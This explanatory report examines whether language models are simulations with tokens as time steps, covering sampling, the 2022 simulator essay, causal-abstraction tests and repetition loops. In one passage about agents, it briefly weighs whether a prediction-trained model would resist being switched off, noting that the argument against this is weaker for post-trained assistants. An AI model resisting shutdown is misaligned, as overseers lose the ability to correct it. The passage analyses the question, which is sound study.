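# Language models as simulations with tokens as time steps: what the analogy says and where it fails

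## How a language model writes text, and what counts as a simulation

A large language model is a neural network that takes a piece of text as input and returns a probability for every unit of text, usually a word or part of a word, that might come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude write their answers by running such a network repeatedly. Each run adds one unit, and the lengthened text becomes the input of the next run. A 2022 online essay popularised the idea that this process is a simulation in which each new unit is one time step. Whether that is right depends on how the text comes about and on what "simulation" means, which is not fully settled.

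### The generation loop

In their widely used textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) follow the unfinished sentence "So long and thanks for" through a model. Before the network processes the sentence, a separate program splits it into tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes. Most common English words are one token, but words in other languages often need more. For example, the German title of Einstein's paper on mass and energy has 12 words and takes 27 tokens.

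The list of possible tokens, the model's vocabulary, comes from a counting procedure, usually byte-pair encoding. Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026), in *Large Language Models*, demonstrate it on the string "abcababc". The most frequent pair of neighbours is "ab", so the procedure replaces it with a new symbol, "d", which gives "dcddc". The most frequent pair is now "dc", which becomes "e", leaving "ede". The same procedure yields tens of thousands of tokens on large collections of real text. Token boundaries therefore depend on how often strings of letters occur, and can fall in the middle of a word.

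The network replaces each token with a list of numbers that it learned in training, and includes information about the token's position. The lists then pass through a stack of layers, from 12 to 96 or more. At every position, each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the list. The list at one position after a given layer is called a hidden state, so five tokens and 12 layers give 60 hidden states. One run of the input through all the layers, ending in probabilities for the next token, is called a forward pass.

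Information travels between positions by a mechanism called attention. In each layer every position i produces three vectors (lists of numbers): a query qᵢ, a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. To find out how much position i should take from an earlier position j, the network multiplies the query of i with the key of j, entry by entry, adds up the results and divides by the square root of the vectors' length d:

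score(i, j) = qᵢ · kⱼ / √d

It then converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one, and position i receives the weighted sum of the values. Real models do this many times in parallel within each layer, with different learned parameters.

In models that write from left to right, j can never be later than i. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate the effect with the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The word "it" means the chicken if the sentence continues "was too tired", and the road if it continues "was too wide". The hidden states at "it" can draw on both "chicken" and "road", but not on any later word. If the next words are "was too tired", the hidden states at "tired" can combine that word with everything before it, but those at "it" do not change.

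For the next token, what counts is the hidden state of the last position after the last layer. From it the network computes one score for each token in the vocabulary, about 128,000 scores in the case of Meta's model Llama 3.1 405B. A function called softmax turns the scores u into probabilities p:

pᵢ = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

The number τ is the temperature, a setting that the user or operator picks. Dividing by a small τ stretches the differences between scores, and dividing by a large one flattens them. Jurafsky and Martin work this out for a toy vocabulary of four words that might follow "So long and thanks for":

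| Token | Score | τ = 0.1 | τ = 0.5 | τ = 1 | τ = 10 | τ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| all | 1.2 | .95 | .59 | .44 | .27 | .25 |
| the | 0.9 | .05 | .32 | .33 | .26 | .25 |
| your | 0.1 | 0 | .07 | .15 | .24 | .25 |
| that | −0.5 | 0 | .02 | .08 | .23 | .25 |

The network outputs a probability for each possible next token, and ordinary code outside the network then picks one. The code could always take the most probable token, but this gives the same text every time, and that text tends to be generic and repetitive. More often the code samples, choosing a token at random in proportion to its probability. When it samples from the full distribution, the thousands of unlikely tokens are together probable enough to turn up regularly and produce odd sentences. Operators therefore usually lower the temperature, which shifts probability toward the likelier tokens, or exclude the least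 likely tokens.

Suppose the draw gives "all". The program appends it, so the context is now "So long and thanks for all". The context is all the tokens available to the model when it computes the next one. A new forward pass gives "the" a probability of .77, "your" .17, "our" .04 and "of" .02. Suppose the draw gives "the". The program appends that too, and the process repeats until the model produces a special token that marks the end or the text reaches a maximum length. A text produced this way is called a rollout. Its probability is the product of the probabilities its tokens had when they were drawn, so the continuation "all the" has a probability of .44 × .77, or about .34.

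The loop never goes back to change a token. Baptista and colleagues point out that picking the most probable token at each step can therefore miss a continuation that is more probable as a whole but begins with a less probable token. Checking every continuation is infeasible, because a vocabulary of 10,000 tokens allows 10⁴⁰ continuations of just ten tokens.

Carried out literally, the loop would also waste work by recomputing every earlier position on each pass. Each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, so adding a token at the end leaves the earlier keys and values unchanged. The program therefore stores them in the key-value cache, where later positions can read them. Each new pass then computes only the column of hidden states for the newest token. Apart from rounding, the probabilities are the same with or without the cache. If the program deleted the cache, it could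 rebuild it from the tokens alone.

### How training sets the probabilities

The scores depend on the network's weights, billions of adjustable numbers that training sets. In the main stage, pretraining, the network receives huge amounts of existing text and computes, at each position, probabilities for the token that comes next. The log loss measures how badly it did:

loss = −log(probability that the model gave to the true next token)

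If the example continues with "all", which has probability .44, the loss is about 0.82 (using natural logarithms). If it continues with "that", which has probability .08, the loss is about 2.53. An algorithm averages the loss over many positions and slightly adjusts all the weights to reduce it.

Pretraining does not involve rollouts. After each position, the network receives the correct next token from the training text regardless of what it predicted, a practice known as teacher forcing. Because the whole text is available from the start, the hardware can process all positions in parallel. The model generates text step by step only when it is used, and pretraining prepares it for this only indirectly, by training it on individual next-token predictions.

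Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text. This is often not what a user wants. Given the prompt "Translate to French: The small dog", an early model in Jurafsky and Martin's examples continued with "The small dog crossed the road." That is a reasonable guess at what might follow on some web page, but it isn't a translation. Developers fix this with further training, called post-training. They first train the model to predict good responses to hundreds of thousands of instructions. Then they show it pairs of responses and shift probability towards the one that people (or another model) preferred. Finally, they reward it for correct answers to problems that a program can check, such as sums.

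The resulting assistant runs on the same loop. When someone asks it who wrote *The Origin of Species*, the software puts the question after a hidden instruction and markers that show whose turn it is, and the model continues that text with "Charles", "Darwin" and an end token. But its probabilities have a different meaning. A base model's probabilities estimate what comes next in existing text. Baptista and colleagues write the goal of the reward stage as a high expected reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the earlier model, so a model trained this way is no longer trained purely to match existing text. This stage does require rollouts, because the model has to write something before it can be rewarded.

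### Simulation, prediction and emulation

Philosophers still disagree about how to define computer simulations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013), a single definition may be inadequate, because people use simulations for different purposes in different fields. In the narrowest sense, a simulation is a program that approximates the behaviour of a mathematical model step by step, typically a set of equations that nobody can solve exactly. That definition is too narrow here, because nobody has written down the equations that govern text.

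Stephan Hartmann's definition of 1996 is wider: a simulation "imitates one process by another process", where a process is something whose state changes in time. Critics objected that this leaves out simulations of a thing's structure. The objection is fair in general, but it matters little when the claim at issue is about steps of time, so Hartmann's sense is the one used from here on. It helps to spell out four parts. Take a program that follows the Sun, the Earth and the Moon:

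- The target is the process that the program imitates, here the motion of the three real bodies.
- The state is what the program keeps track of at any one moment, here a list of positions and velocities.
- The transition rule takes the present state and gives the next one, or probabilities for it. Here it is the law of gravity, applied over one day.
- The mapping connects the program's states with the target's: these three numbers are the position of the Moon in kilometres, and one step is one day.

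A simulation can have all four parts and still be inaccurate. Paul Humphreys's 2004 definition requires the underlying model to represent its target correctly. Ramón Alvarado's 2023 definition requires only that somebody designed the model to mimic the target, or supposed that it does. Alvarado's definition seems better here, because a weather simulation that gets tomorrow's rain wrong is still a simulation of the weather. It would also be odd to have to check the forecast against the actual weather before calling the program a simulation.

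Prediction differs from simulation, although people often simulate in order to predict. Someone who wants the date of the next solar eclipse can look it up in a printed table, or can start from today's positions and advance the orbits day by day until the Moon passes in front of the Sun. Both methods may give the same date, but only the second also gives the positions on the days in between and lets the person change the Moon's motion to see what happens. Looking up the date is not a simulation, even if the table came from an orbital calculation.

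Language models come from machine learning, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as quite distinct from simulation. It describes simulations as mostly starting from established theory and known causes, and machine learning as suited to cases where the causes are unknown or absent. It also notes that, at a high enough level of abstraction, both methods aim to predict the possible states of a system. This shared aim makes it easy to go from saying that a model predicts to saying that it simulates.

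An emulation is a simulation that also copies the target's parts and how they interact, at some chosen level of detail. For example, a program simulates an old pocket calculator's display if it shows the same thing as the calculator after every key press. To emulate the calculator's chip, a program has to reproduce it circuit by circuit, including its faults.

Not everyone uses the words this way, and *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) notes that people often use "simulation" and "emulation" interchangeably. The report's own distinction goes back to Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for copying brains in software. It defines a simulation as something that matches the target's outputs, given the same inputs and starting conditions, but need not reproduce the internal causes. An emulation matches the outputs because it implements those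 causes.

Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model might imitate the writer's style and opinions very well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up, whereas an emulation of the writer's brain would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. This is a thought experiment, but the reasoning is sound because a diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

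This report agrees with Zanichelli and colleagues about emulation but defines simulation more strictly. Under the four-part definition, an accurate eclipse table is not a simulation of the solar system, because it has no state that changes from day to day. It would count as one if matching outputs were enough.

### Rules and the patterns they move

The Game of Life, which John Conway devised in 1970, shows why it matters to distinguish a transition rule from the things that appear when it runs. The game uses a grid of square cells, where each cell is either live or dead and has eight neighbours. At each step, a live cell with two or three live neighbours stays alive, a dead cell with exactly three becomes live, and every other cell dies or stays dead. The player sets up the first grid and makes no further moves.

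One starting pattern of five live cells, the glider, changes shape at each step and returns to its original form every four steps, one cell further along the diagonal. Left alone, it crosses the grid indefinitely. No cell moves, and the rule contains nothing about gliders, directions or travel. The glider has a speed and can be destroyed in a collision, but neither is true of the rule, which applies in the same way after the collision. From other starting grids, the same rule produces blocks that stay still or bars that flip back and forth. A description of the glider is therefore not a description of the rule, even though the rule produces everything the glider does.

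The Game of Life also has a state and a transition rule, but it doesn't simulate anything because it has no target and no mapping. Moving forward in steps is therefore not enough to make something a simulation, and neither is using chance. For example, one can estimate π by dropping objects at random on a square with a circle drawn inside it and counting how many land in the circle. Some philosophers deny that such "Monte Carlo" methods are genuine simulations, because the random drops do not represent any process in the world.

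Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation also runs on a board of squares. The squares come in two colours, which stand for two groups of people choosing where to live, and each person prefers neighbours from their own group. Schelling found that even mild preferences led, after several rounds, to a fully divided board. The mechanism is not very different from Conway's game, but because Schelling's squares represent people, we can ask whether real neighbourhoods divide in the same way. We can't ask this kind of question about a glider, because it doesn't represent anything outside the game.

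## What the claim says, and three ways to read it

The essay that popularised the simulation idea appeared in September 2022, less than three months before ChatGPT. Its author had used OpenAI's base model GPT-3 to write texts of up to hundreds of pages, and thought none of the usual categories of AI fitted the model. The essay proposed a new category for such models, the simulator, and called the characters and processes that appear in the text simulacra (singular: simulacrum).

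### From prediction to simulation

The argument starts with the log loss. Suppose that after a certain context, the training text continues with "all" 70% of the time and with "the" 30% of the time. A model that gives exactly these probabilities has an average loss of 0.61. A more confident model, with 90% on "all" and 10% on "the", has an average loss of 0.76, and one that puts 50% on each has 0.69. In general, if qᵢ is the true probability of token i and pᵢ is the model's, the average loss is

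−Σᵢ qᵢ log pᵢ

and it is lowest when p equals q. Training therefore rewards a model for matching the probabilities with which the training text moves from one context to the next.

The second premise is that anyone can apply such a model repeatedly, as the generation loop does. An image classifier can't be looped this way, because its answer "cat" is not a new image to classify. The author illustrates the loop with the sentence "The answer is a question". The word "is" is the right answer to the context "The answer", and it then becomes part of the context for the next right answer, "a".

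The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. So a model that has the right probability for every next token also has the right probability for every whole text, and as the loss falls, rollouts should become harder to tell apart from real documents. The author acknowledges that this assumes training produces a network that does what the loss rewards.

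In physics, someone who watches enough falling and orbiting bodies can work out a law of motion and apply it to arrangements that nobody has seen. The essay compares the training texts to the observed motions, the model to a compressed law that accounts for them, and a prompt to a new starting arrangement. Under Alvarado's definition, a wrong law still produces a simulation, but one that drifts away from reality.

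Finally, the author separates the law from the things that obey it. The laws of physics have no goals, although they govern animals that do. In a story about a thief and a detective, the same model generates the actions of both, and the thief gets caught if such stories tend to end that way. Both characters disappear when the scene changes. The author compares the model to the rule of the Game of Life and the characters to gliders. A good predictor can therefore produce characters with any goals, and with any level of skill up to its own limit. Better prediction doesn't always produce cleverer characters, since predicting a fool accurately means reproducing the fool's mistakes.

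In one of the essay's examples, a student fails a test. Nobody concludes that the laws of physics have not mastered the material, because the same laws govern the student at the next desk, who passed. The author thinks people make this mistake with language models when they treat one wrong answer as the limit of what the model can do. There was some evidence for this at the time, as researchers had raised GPT-3's scores by rewording the prompt. Just changing the order of the examples in a prompt could improve accuracy by up to 30%.

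The example has a weakness, which the author partly concedes. A student's knowledge is in the student, not in the laws of physics. But when a character in a generated text names the capital of France, that knowledge comes largely from the model's weights. So if a model fails under many different prompts, that is evidence about the model and not just about the prompts.

### The categories that the essay rejects

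Writers on AI safety had mostly discussed agents, oracles, genies and tools. An agent acts to bring about a goal. The author argues that if GPT-3 were an agent whose goal was to predict text well, it should try to make its text easier to predict and resist being switched off. Pretraining gives no reason to expect either, because the model predicts existing text instead of generating its own, so it never gains from making later text easier to predict. This argument is good for base models but much weaker for today's assistants, because post-training rewards them for whole responses.

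An oracle gives true answers, but the log loss rewards likely continuations. If people usually repeat a popular error in some context, the error is the better prediction. The author also thought that treating GPT-3 as an oracle led researchers to test it with single questions and overlook that it could work towards an answer in several steps. A tool does one kind of job and a genie carries out commands. GPT-3 could do both with a suitable prompt, but these are only two of the many patterns in its training text.

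The closest category is behaviour cloning, training a system to copy a demonstrator's recorded actions. The author accepts that GPT-3 is an example, but objects to the usual picture of one demonstrator and one copy. GPT-3's training text comes from a huge number of people, and most prompts don't appear in it. The context also changes with every token, so the person the model imitates can change partway through a text.

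The author added that a copy can outperform its demonstrators, and gave the example of the Decision Transformer, a model that learns from records of games and simulated robot tasks. This example was wrong. A researcher who had tested the system replied that after learning from random play, it performed only 4% as well as it did after learning from expert play, and the author accepted the correction. A model might still outperform its demonstrators by combining what different people know.

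An appendix to the essay compares GPT-3 with other systems that resemble simulators. These are some of its entries, leaving out two columns about training:

| System | Naturally produces rollouts | Rule is distinct from what it produces | Involves chance | Treats its input as partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 and similar models | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| BERT, a model that fills in missing words | no | yes | yes | yes |
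| Behaviour cloning | yes | no | yes | yes |
| Human imagination | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Physics | yes | yes | yes | no |
| SimCity, a game about running a city | yes | yes | yes | no |
| The Game of Life | yes | yes | no | no |

The last column marks the biggest difference between a language model and a law of physics. A grid in the Game of Life contains everything the rule needs to produce the next grid, but a page of text leaves out facts that affect how it continues. If a detective story breaks off before the last chapter, the text may not settle who the murderer is, or even whether the story is a parody, and the model has to guess from the clues.

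The table also shows that the author uses "simulator" loosely, since it includes the Game of Life, which has no target. A language model needs a target if its text is to simulate anything. For a base model, the obvious candidate is how texts like those in its training data unfold.

### Which parts make up the simulator

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) uses the essay's vocabulary to describe chatbots but defines the simulator differently. It includes the base model, the sampling procedure and any interface through which the user takes turns with the model.

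This seems right, because the way a program picks from the network's probabilities can change the result. In *Heads or Tails* (2025), Simmons imagines a language model that responds to the prompt "flip a coin" with "Heads" at a probability of 0.51 and "Tails" at 0.49. If the program draws at random, it produces a nearly fair coin. If it always takes the more probable token, it gets heads every time. Simmons measured a distance from a fair coin of about 0.01 in the first case and 0.5 in the second, on a scale where 0 means identical probabilities and 1 means no overlap. The network is the same in both cases, so the transition rule has to include the sampling.

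Shanahan and colleagues also doubt that a chatbot plays one definite character. At the start of a conversation many characters fit the context, and each new token rules some of them out. They illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks the chatbot to think of an object, asks yes-or-no questions about it, then gives up and asks what it was. If the user then regenerates the last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object that also fits all the earlier answers. A person who had picked an object at the start could not honestly do this.

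Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could avoid the problem by writing its choice in notes that the user can't see. They take no position on whether the model represents its possible characters internally.

### Three readings of the claim

The sentence "a language model is a simulator" can express at least three different claims.

On the text reading, the growing text is the simulation. The context is the state, each new token is one step, and the model and the sampling procedure together define the transition rule. This reading doesn't cover how the network computes its probabilities.

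On the internal reading, the model computes each token by simulating whatever would produce the text. To continue a letter from an angry customer, for example, it would represent the customer's state of mind, simulate how it changes, and read off the next word. The simulation takes place in the hidden states and could take many steps to produce a single token.

On the character reading, the model is, or contains, the person who seems to speak. If a chatbot writes that it misses its childhood home, this reading implies that the model, or something inside it, misses a childhood home, while the text reading implies only that the text now has a character who does.

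The text reading can be true when the internal reading is false. The Game of Life on a four-by-four board has only 65,536 possible grids, so a program could store the successor of each one and look it up without counting neighbours. It would display the same patterns as a program that did count them. Similarly, a text that unfolds like a simulation does not show how the model computed each step. The reverse is also possible, since a model could run an internal simulation to predict one token and then stop, without producing a growing text.

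Most of the essay fits the text reading. But the author also writes that training pushes models to reverse-engineer the "physics" of their training text, and some readers, including the writer of a long critical review, took the essay to be about the inside of the model. In the discussion that followed, one participant proposed separating the two readings by treating each added token as a step and the long string of tokens as the simulation. The participant said that computing a single token is very probably not a simulation of anything, and preferred to call it a prediction. They thought that calling the model itself a simulation was like calling the laws of physics a simulation.

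Another participant replied that "an LLM [large language model] is a simulation" is fair if it means only a rough statistical imitation of human writing. This participant called conventional weather forecasting programs emulations because they divide the atmosphere into small cells and calculate how they interact. The participant called GraphCast, a Google DeepMind system that learned from past weather how the weather tends to develop, a simulation, and put language models in the same category. The participant said the imitation has to be rough because a brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses and the models of the time had at most 10¹² parameters.

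The two disagreed mainly about words, since neither believed the model contains a detailed working copy of a writer. The first participant's usage is clearer, though, and closer to the four-part definition.

A more serious objection in the same discussion was that the text reading is nearly empty. AlphaZero, a program that plays chess and similar games, also looks ahead from one position to the next, as do many other systems that feed their results back in, so calling them all simulators explains little. The reply was that AlphaZero, given the first twenty moves of a game by the former world champion Magnus Carlsen, would not continue like Carlsen. Its training pushes it towards the strongest move, whoever made the earlier ones, whereas a base model's training pushes it to continue in the way that the beginning suggests.

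This gives the text reading some predictive content. Another participant's rule of thumb for guessing what a base model will write is to work out what most likely produced the context, and then what that person or process would write next. The rule is useful as a first approximation, but it is not literally true. The person who made up a factoring puzzle may know the factors of a huge number, but the model will not find them just because that person would write them down.

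### An exact test

Research on causal abstraction, which studies when a simple description of a system gets the system's causes right, offers a sharper way to compare the readings. Let x be the state of a detailed system and F the rule that moves it forward one step. Let τ be a translation from its states into the states of a simpler system, which has its own rule G. The two systems match if

τ(F(x)) = G(τ(x))

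for every state x in the range of interest. Stepping first and translating afterwards has to give the same result as translating first and stepping afterwards.

A clock shows how this can fail. Let F move the clock forward by one minute, and let τ keep only the hour. The translated state is "3" at both 3:10 and 3:59, but a minute later it is still "3" in the first case and "4" in the second. No rule G can give both results from the same "3", so the hour alone can't serve as the state when each step is a minute. If each step is an hour, G adds one hour. In general, as *Autonomous Physical Computation* (2026) sets out, any two detailed states with the same translation must lead to states that also have the same translation. Real systems rarely match perfectly, so *When does a control system compute?* (2026) defines a version in which the two results need only agree within a chosen tolerance.

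Checking the equation on a single run proves little. Someone could pair each tick of a clock with the next word of *Hamlet* and announce that the clock computes the play. For this reason Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, require the match to survive interventions, which are deliberate changes to the system while it runs. Their condition is

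τ(Run(L with change i)) = Run(H with change ω(i))

where L is the detailed system, H is the simple one, and ω translates changes to L into changes to H.

They explain this with a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The input is two pairs of objects, and the answer is "yes" if both pairs match or both are mismatched. A simple procedure checks each pair and then compares the results. Suppose the first pair matches and the second does not, so the answer is "no". If someone changes the second result to "match" before the comparison, the answer becomes "yes". To pass the test, a neural network must have something in its hidden states that corresponds to the second result, and changing it must flip the network's answer in the same way. Geiger and colleagues report that a trained network passed, although no group of individual neurons corresponded to that result. They first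 had to rotate the coordinates of a hidden layer so that each result lay along its own directions.

Whether a network matches an algorithm depends critically on which translations are allowed. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved that if the translation can be as complicated as one likes, then under fairly weak assumptions any network matches any algorithm. They also tested language models with random weights, which had learned nothing, against an algorithm that works out who receives something in a sentence. With a flexible enough translation, the models passed every time, so the match came from the translation rather than from anything in the models.

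Allowing only simple translations, such as rotations, removes this problem but could miss information that a network stores in a more complicated form. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to balance these two risks. Geiger and colleagues are willing to say that a network implements an algorithm even under a strange translation, but they think such a match explains little unless it also predicts what the network does with new inputs. It is sensible to require here that the translation be simple and that it keep working on inputs not used to find it.

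For the text reading, F is a forward pass followed by a random draw, and G is the process by which real texts of that kind continue. Because both involve chance, the test compares probabilities. Simmons applies this test to the coin, with an observer who may write "flip a coin", "toss a coin" or "simulate a coin". A model passes if it gives heads and tails equally often, and fails if it gives heads 90% of the time. A model that writes "H" and "T" also fails if the observer counts only "Heads" and "Tails", but passes if the observer accepts the abbreviations. So whether the text simulates something depends partly on who interprets it.

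The coin example involves a single token and no interventions, and a program with a random number generator and two stored words would also pass. A longer text has to pass at every step, and its state has to be the whole context, not just a summary of the plot. The same quarrel between the same two people is likely to end differently in a comedy than in a tragedy, so "two people are quarrelling" has the same defect as the hour on the clock.

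The internal reading requires much stronger evidence than accurate output. Researchers would have to find hidden states that correspond to states of the writer, or of the situation in the text, and show that they change as the real process does while the model computes a token. If the researchers changed one of these states, say from an angry customer to a satisfied one, the later hidden states and the next token would have to change as a real customer's state and words would. Being able to read the customer's mood from the hidden states would not be enough, since the model might store the mood without simulating how it changes.

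For the character reading to hold, the model would have to contain states that translate into a whole person's memories, beliefs and aims, and these states would have to last from one token to the next and cause what the character says. The chatbot in the game of twenty questions fails this test for at least one belief, because nothing in it had settled which object the character had in mind. A model that passed completely would contain something organised like the character. Philosophers of mind have long disputed whether that would make it a person or only a very good simulation of one, and the equation does not settle the dispute.

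## The text as a system that changes one token at a time

If we treat the text as a system, the context is its state and each new token is one time step. This description is precise enough that we can use mathematics to answer some questions exactly, such as how likely a model is to leave a loop in which it keeps repeating the same sentence. For other questions, the mathematics has so far provided only terms for describing them.

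### States and steps

In January 2023 Jan K proposed the name "semiotic physics" for the study of the rules by which a language model's text unfolds (semiotics is the study of signs). The proposal came out of a seminar series on the simulator essay. It splits the generation loop into a transition rule φ, which gives the probabilities for the next token, and a sampling procedure, which draws one. An evolution operator combines the two and appends the token y to the context xₙ:

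xₙ₊₁ = (xₙ, y), with y drawn from φ(xₙ)

Statisticians call such a system an autoregressive model, meaning one that predicts the next value of a series from the values before it. *Stochastic Dynamics of Generative AI* (Krishnamurthy, Zhang and Snow, 2026) describes a language model as an autoregressive model whose predictions can depend on as many as a million previous tokens. In the paper's terms, pretraining estimates the rule φ and generation samples from it.

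Jan K called a single token the state and the whole sequence the trajectory to keep the formulas simpler. Several readers objected that the state has to be the whole sequence. One gave the example of writing out the digits of π. After "3.1" the next digit is 4, and after "3.141" it is 5, although both end in 1. The readers were right, and a very small model shows what goes wrong when a single token is treated as the state.

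### A model with two tokens

Suppose a model has only two tokens, A and B, and remembers only the last two it wrote. It then has four possible states:

| Last two tokens | Probability that A comes next | State after A | State after B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AA | 0.95 | AA | AB |
| BA | 0.6 | AA | AB |
| AB | 0.5 | BA | BB |
| BB | 0.5 | BA | BB |

This is a Markov chain, a system in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the present state.

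The last token alone is not a state. The chance that the next token is A is 0.95 after AA but 0.6 after BA, so the last token has the same defect as the hour on the clock. An observer who recorded only the last token would find that A follows A about 92% of the time. A chain built on that figure would produce the right proportion of As and the right average length for an unbroken run of As, which is 13. But only 8% of its runs of As would consist of a single A, compared with 40% in the real model, where B follows BA with probability 0.4.

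Some of the past is irrelevant. AB and BB have the same probabilities and lead to the same next states, so they can be merged into one state, "the last token was B", without changing the probabilities of later tokens.

How much time does the chain spend in AA? In the long run it must enter AA as often as it leaves. It leaves with probability 0.05 per step and can enter only from BA, with probability 0.6, so

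0.05 × (share of time in AA) = 0.6 × (share of time in BA)

BA therefore gets one twelfth of AA's share, and by the same reasoning, so do AB and BB. The four shares add up to 100%, so AA has 80% and each of the others has just under 7%.

The chance of leaving AA is 0.05 at every step, so a visit lasts 1/0.05 = 20 steps on average. At a temperature of 0.5, softmax squares the two probabilities and rescales them, which cuts the chance of leaving to about 0.0028 and lengthens the average visit to about 360 steps. At a temperature of 2, the average visit lasts about five steps.

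### The same description of a real model

*Large Language Models as Markov Chains* (Zekri, Odonnat et al., 2024) applies this description to any model with a limited vocabulary and a limited context window, the largest number of tokens it can take as input. Each text that fits in the window is a state. When the window is full, the oldest token drops out as a new one is added. A model with a vocabulary of two tokens and a window of three has 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 states, counting the texts of one, two and three tokens.

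They proved that such a chain has exactly one set of long-run shares, called its stationary distribution, whatever the prompt was. They also proved a limit on how far the chain can still be from it after n steps. For a window of K tokens, the remaining difference is at most

(1 − 2ε)^(⌊n/K⌋ − 1)

where ε is the smallest probability of getting from one full window to another in K steps, and ⌊n/K⌋ is n/K rounded down. To illustrate this, they trained a tiny network with 14 states on a sequence of 40 binary digits. At a temperature of 1 it settled into its long-run shares after about 300 steps, and at a temperature of 2 after about 30. At 0.2 it had not settled after a million.

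The theorems are correct, but they have little bearing on any text that a person will read. GPT-3 has roughly 10⁹⁶²⁸ possible full windows. The probabilities of ending up in each add up to one, so the smallest is at most 10⁻⁹⁶²⁸, and the limit on the difference stays close to 1 until n is astronomically large. Zekri and colleagues suggest that the long-run shares could represent the model's understanding of language. This seems doubtful, since no real text comes close to them.

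A critic of the simulator essay made the more basic objection that any random process becomes a Markov chain if its entire history counts as the state. A Markov chain is useful because its future depends only on its present state, but here that state includes the entire past.

The complaint is justified. The proof by Zekri and colleagues does not depend on what the network has learned, and it would also cover a network with random weights. So being a Markov chain is no evidence that a language model's text simulates anything. The reply in the same discussion accepted this, but said that the interesting structure has to come from the training text, which the model learns to imitate. The question is then about the particular probabilities that a trained model has. In the two-token model, AA is hard to leave because of the 0.95 probability, not because there are four states, and in a real model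 such probabilities come from training.

### A coin that gets stuck

Jan K studied simulated coin flips in ada, one of OpenAI's smaller models, by allowing it only two tokens, "0" for tails and "1" for heads. The sequences ended in tails much more often than in heads, and each flip depended on the earlier ones. After four or five identical flips in a row, the model continued the pattern with a probability close to one. As a result, the most probable sequence was all zeros, and its probability fell far more slowly with length than that of a sequence of fair flips, which halves with each flip.

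Ada's simulation of a coin fails the kind of test that Simmons used, because real flips don't depend on earlier ones. But the experiment shows how a text can get stuck repeating one token. Every zero the model writes becomes part of the context and makes the next zero more likely.

Jan K's first proposition was originally that the probability of a particular text shrinks to zero as the text gets longer. Readers pointed out that a strong enough loop is a counterexample, even if no single step is certain. Suppose a model is repeating zeros, and from the second zero onward, the nth has probability 1 − 1/n². Each probability is below 1, but their product approaches one half rather than zero, so after the first zero the model has an even chance of writing zeros forever.

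In February 2023 Jan K added the condition that all but a few tokens have a probability no higher than some fixed number below 1. If that number is 0.99, a particular text of 1,000 tokens has a probability of at most 0.00004. The corrected proposition is a theorem, but it is not surprising, because any particular sequence of 1,000 dice rolls is also very unlikely. Jan K accepts that a real model in a very strong loop might not meet the condition.

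The second proposition is about all the routes from one token to another, such as "and a", "with a" and "versus a" between "cat" and "dog". According to the proposition, the total probability of all long routes shrinks at the same exponential rate as the probability of the single most likely one. Jan K rewrote this too and added a proof, but it still fails for a fair coin. The tenth flip is heads with probability 1/2, while each particular sequence of ten flips has probability 1/1,024, and every extra flip doubles the ratio between the two. The proof leaves out the exponential growth in the number of routes. Estimating the total from the most likely route is reasonable only where a few routes have most of the probability, as in a loop.

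### When a loop has no exit

Full-size models also fall into loops, in which they repeat a line until they reach the length limit. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, ask when a model can still get out. As long as the text stays in the loop, everyone knows what the context will be at each step. The probability of completing another m repetitions is therefore a plain product:

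P(m more repetitions) = Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Qₘ

Each Q is the product of the probabilities of all the tokens in one repetition. A program can compute them in a single forward pass, without waiting for the model to generate a loop.

If the program samples from the full distribution, the model has some chance of leaving the loop at every step. Many programs instead use top-p sampling, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a total probability of, say, 0.9. If the loop's next token has a probability of 0.9 or more, it is the only token kept, and the model is certain to continue the loop at that step. Lowering the temperature first reduces the probability needed for this to happen. At a temperature of 0.7, a token that had a probability of 0.823 before the temperature was applied is certain to be chosen.

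To measure how often real models meet the theorems' conditions, Chen and Wang tested eleven open models with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They gave the models sentences and short structured passages repeated up to 200 times. With top-p sampling at 0.9, between 71% and 100% of the passages were still locked through the last ten repetitions, while none were with full sampling. The repetitions were artificial, so these figures don't show how often models enter loops by themselves. With default settings and no artificial repetition, Llama 3.1 8B looped in 7% of its responses to prompts for prose and 16% of its responses to prompts for structured output, such as lists of records.

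The theorem about long-run shares assumes that every token keeps some probability, so locking also limits where it applies. If a model has two different loops that lock, the prompt and the early draws can determine which one the text ends up in.

### How hard it is to leave

Farid (2026), in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems*, compares escape from a loop to a physics problem in which random knocks eventually push a particle out of a well. The deeper the well and the weaker the knocks, the longer the escape takes.

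The comparison is part of a larger scheme in which a language model has three clocks, which count the layers of a forward pass, the weight updates in training, and the tokens of a generated text. The model runs through all its layers to generate each token, though whether the layers are steps of an inner process is a separate question. Training has ended by then, so the weights stay fixed while the model generates text.

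In a loop, the depth of the well is the gap Δ between the score of the token that continues the loop and the score of a competing token. The temperature τ plays the part of the knocks. The probability of staying in the loop for one step is

P(stay) = 1 / (1 + Σ exp(−Δ/τ))

with the sum over all the other tokens. If only one competitor matters and the temperature is low, the chance of leaving is about exp(−Δ/τ), which has the same form as the Arrhenius law for the rate of chemical reactions.

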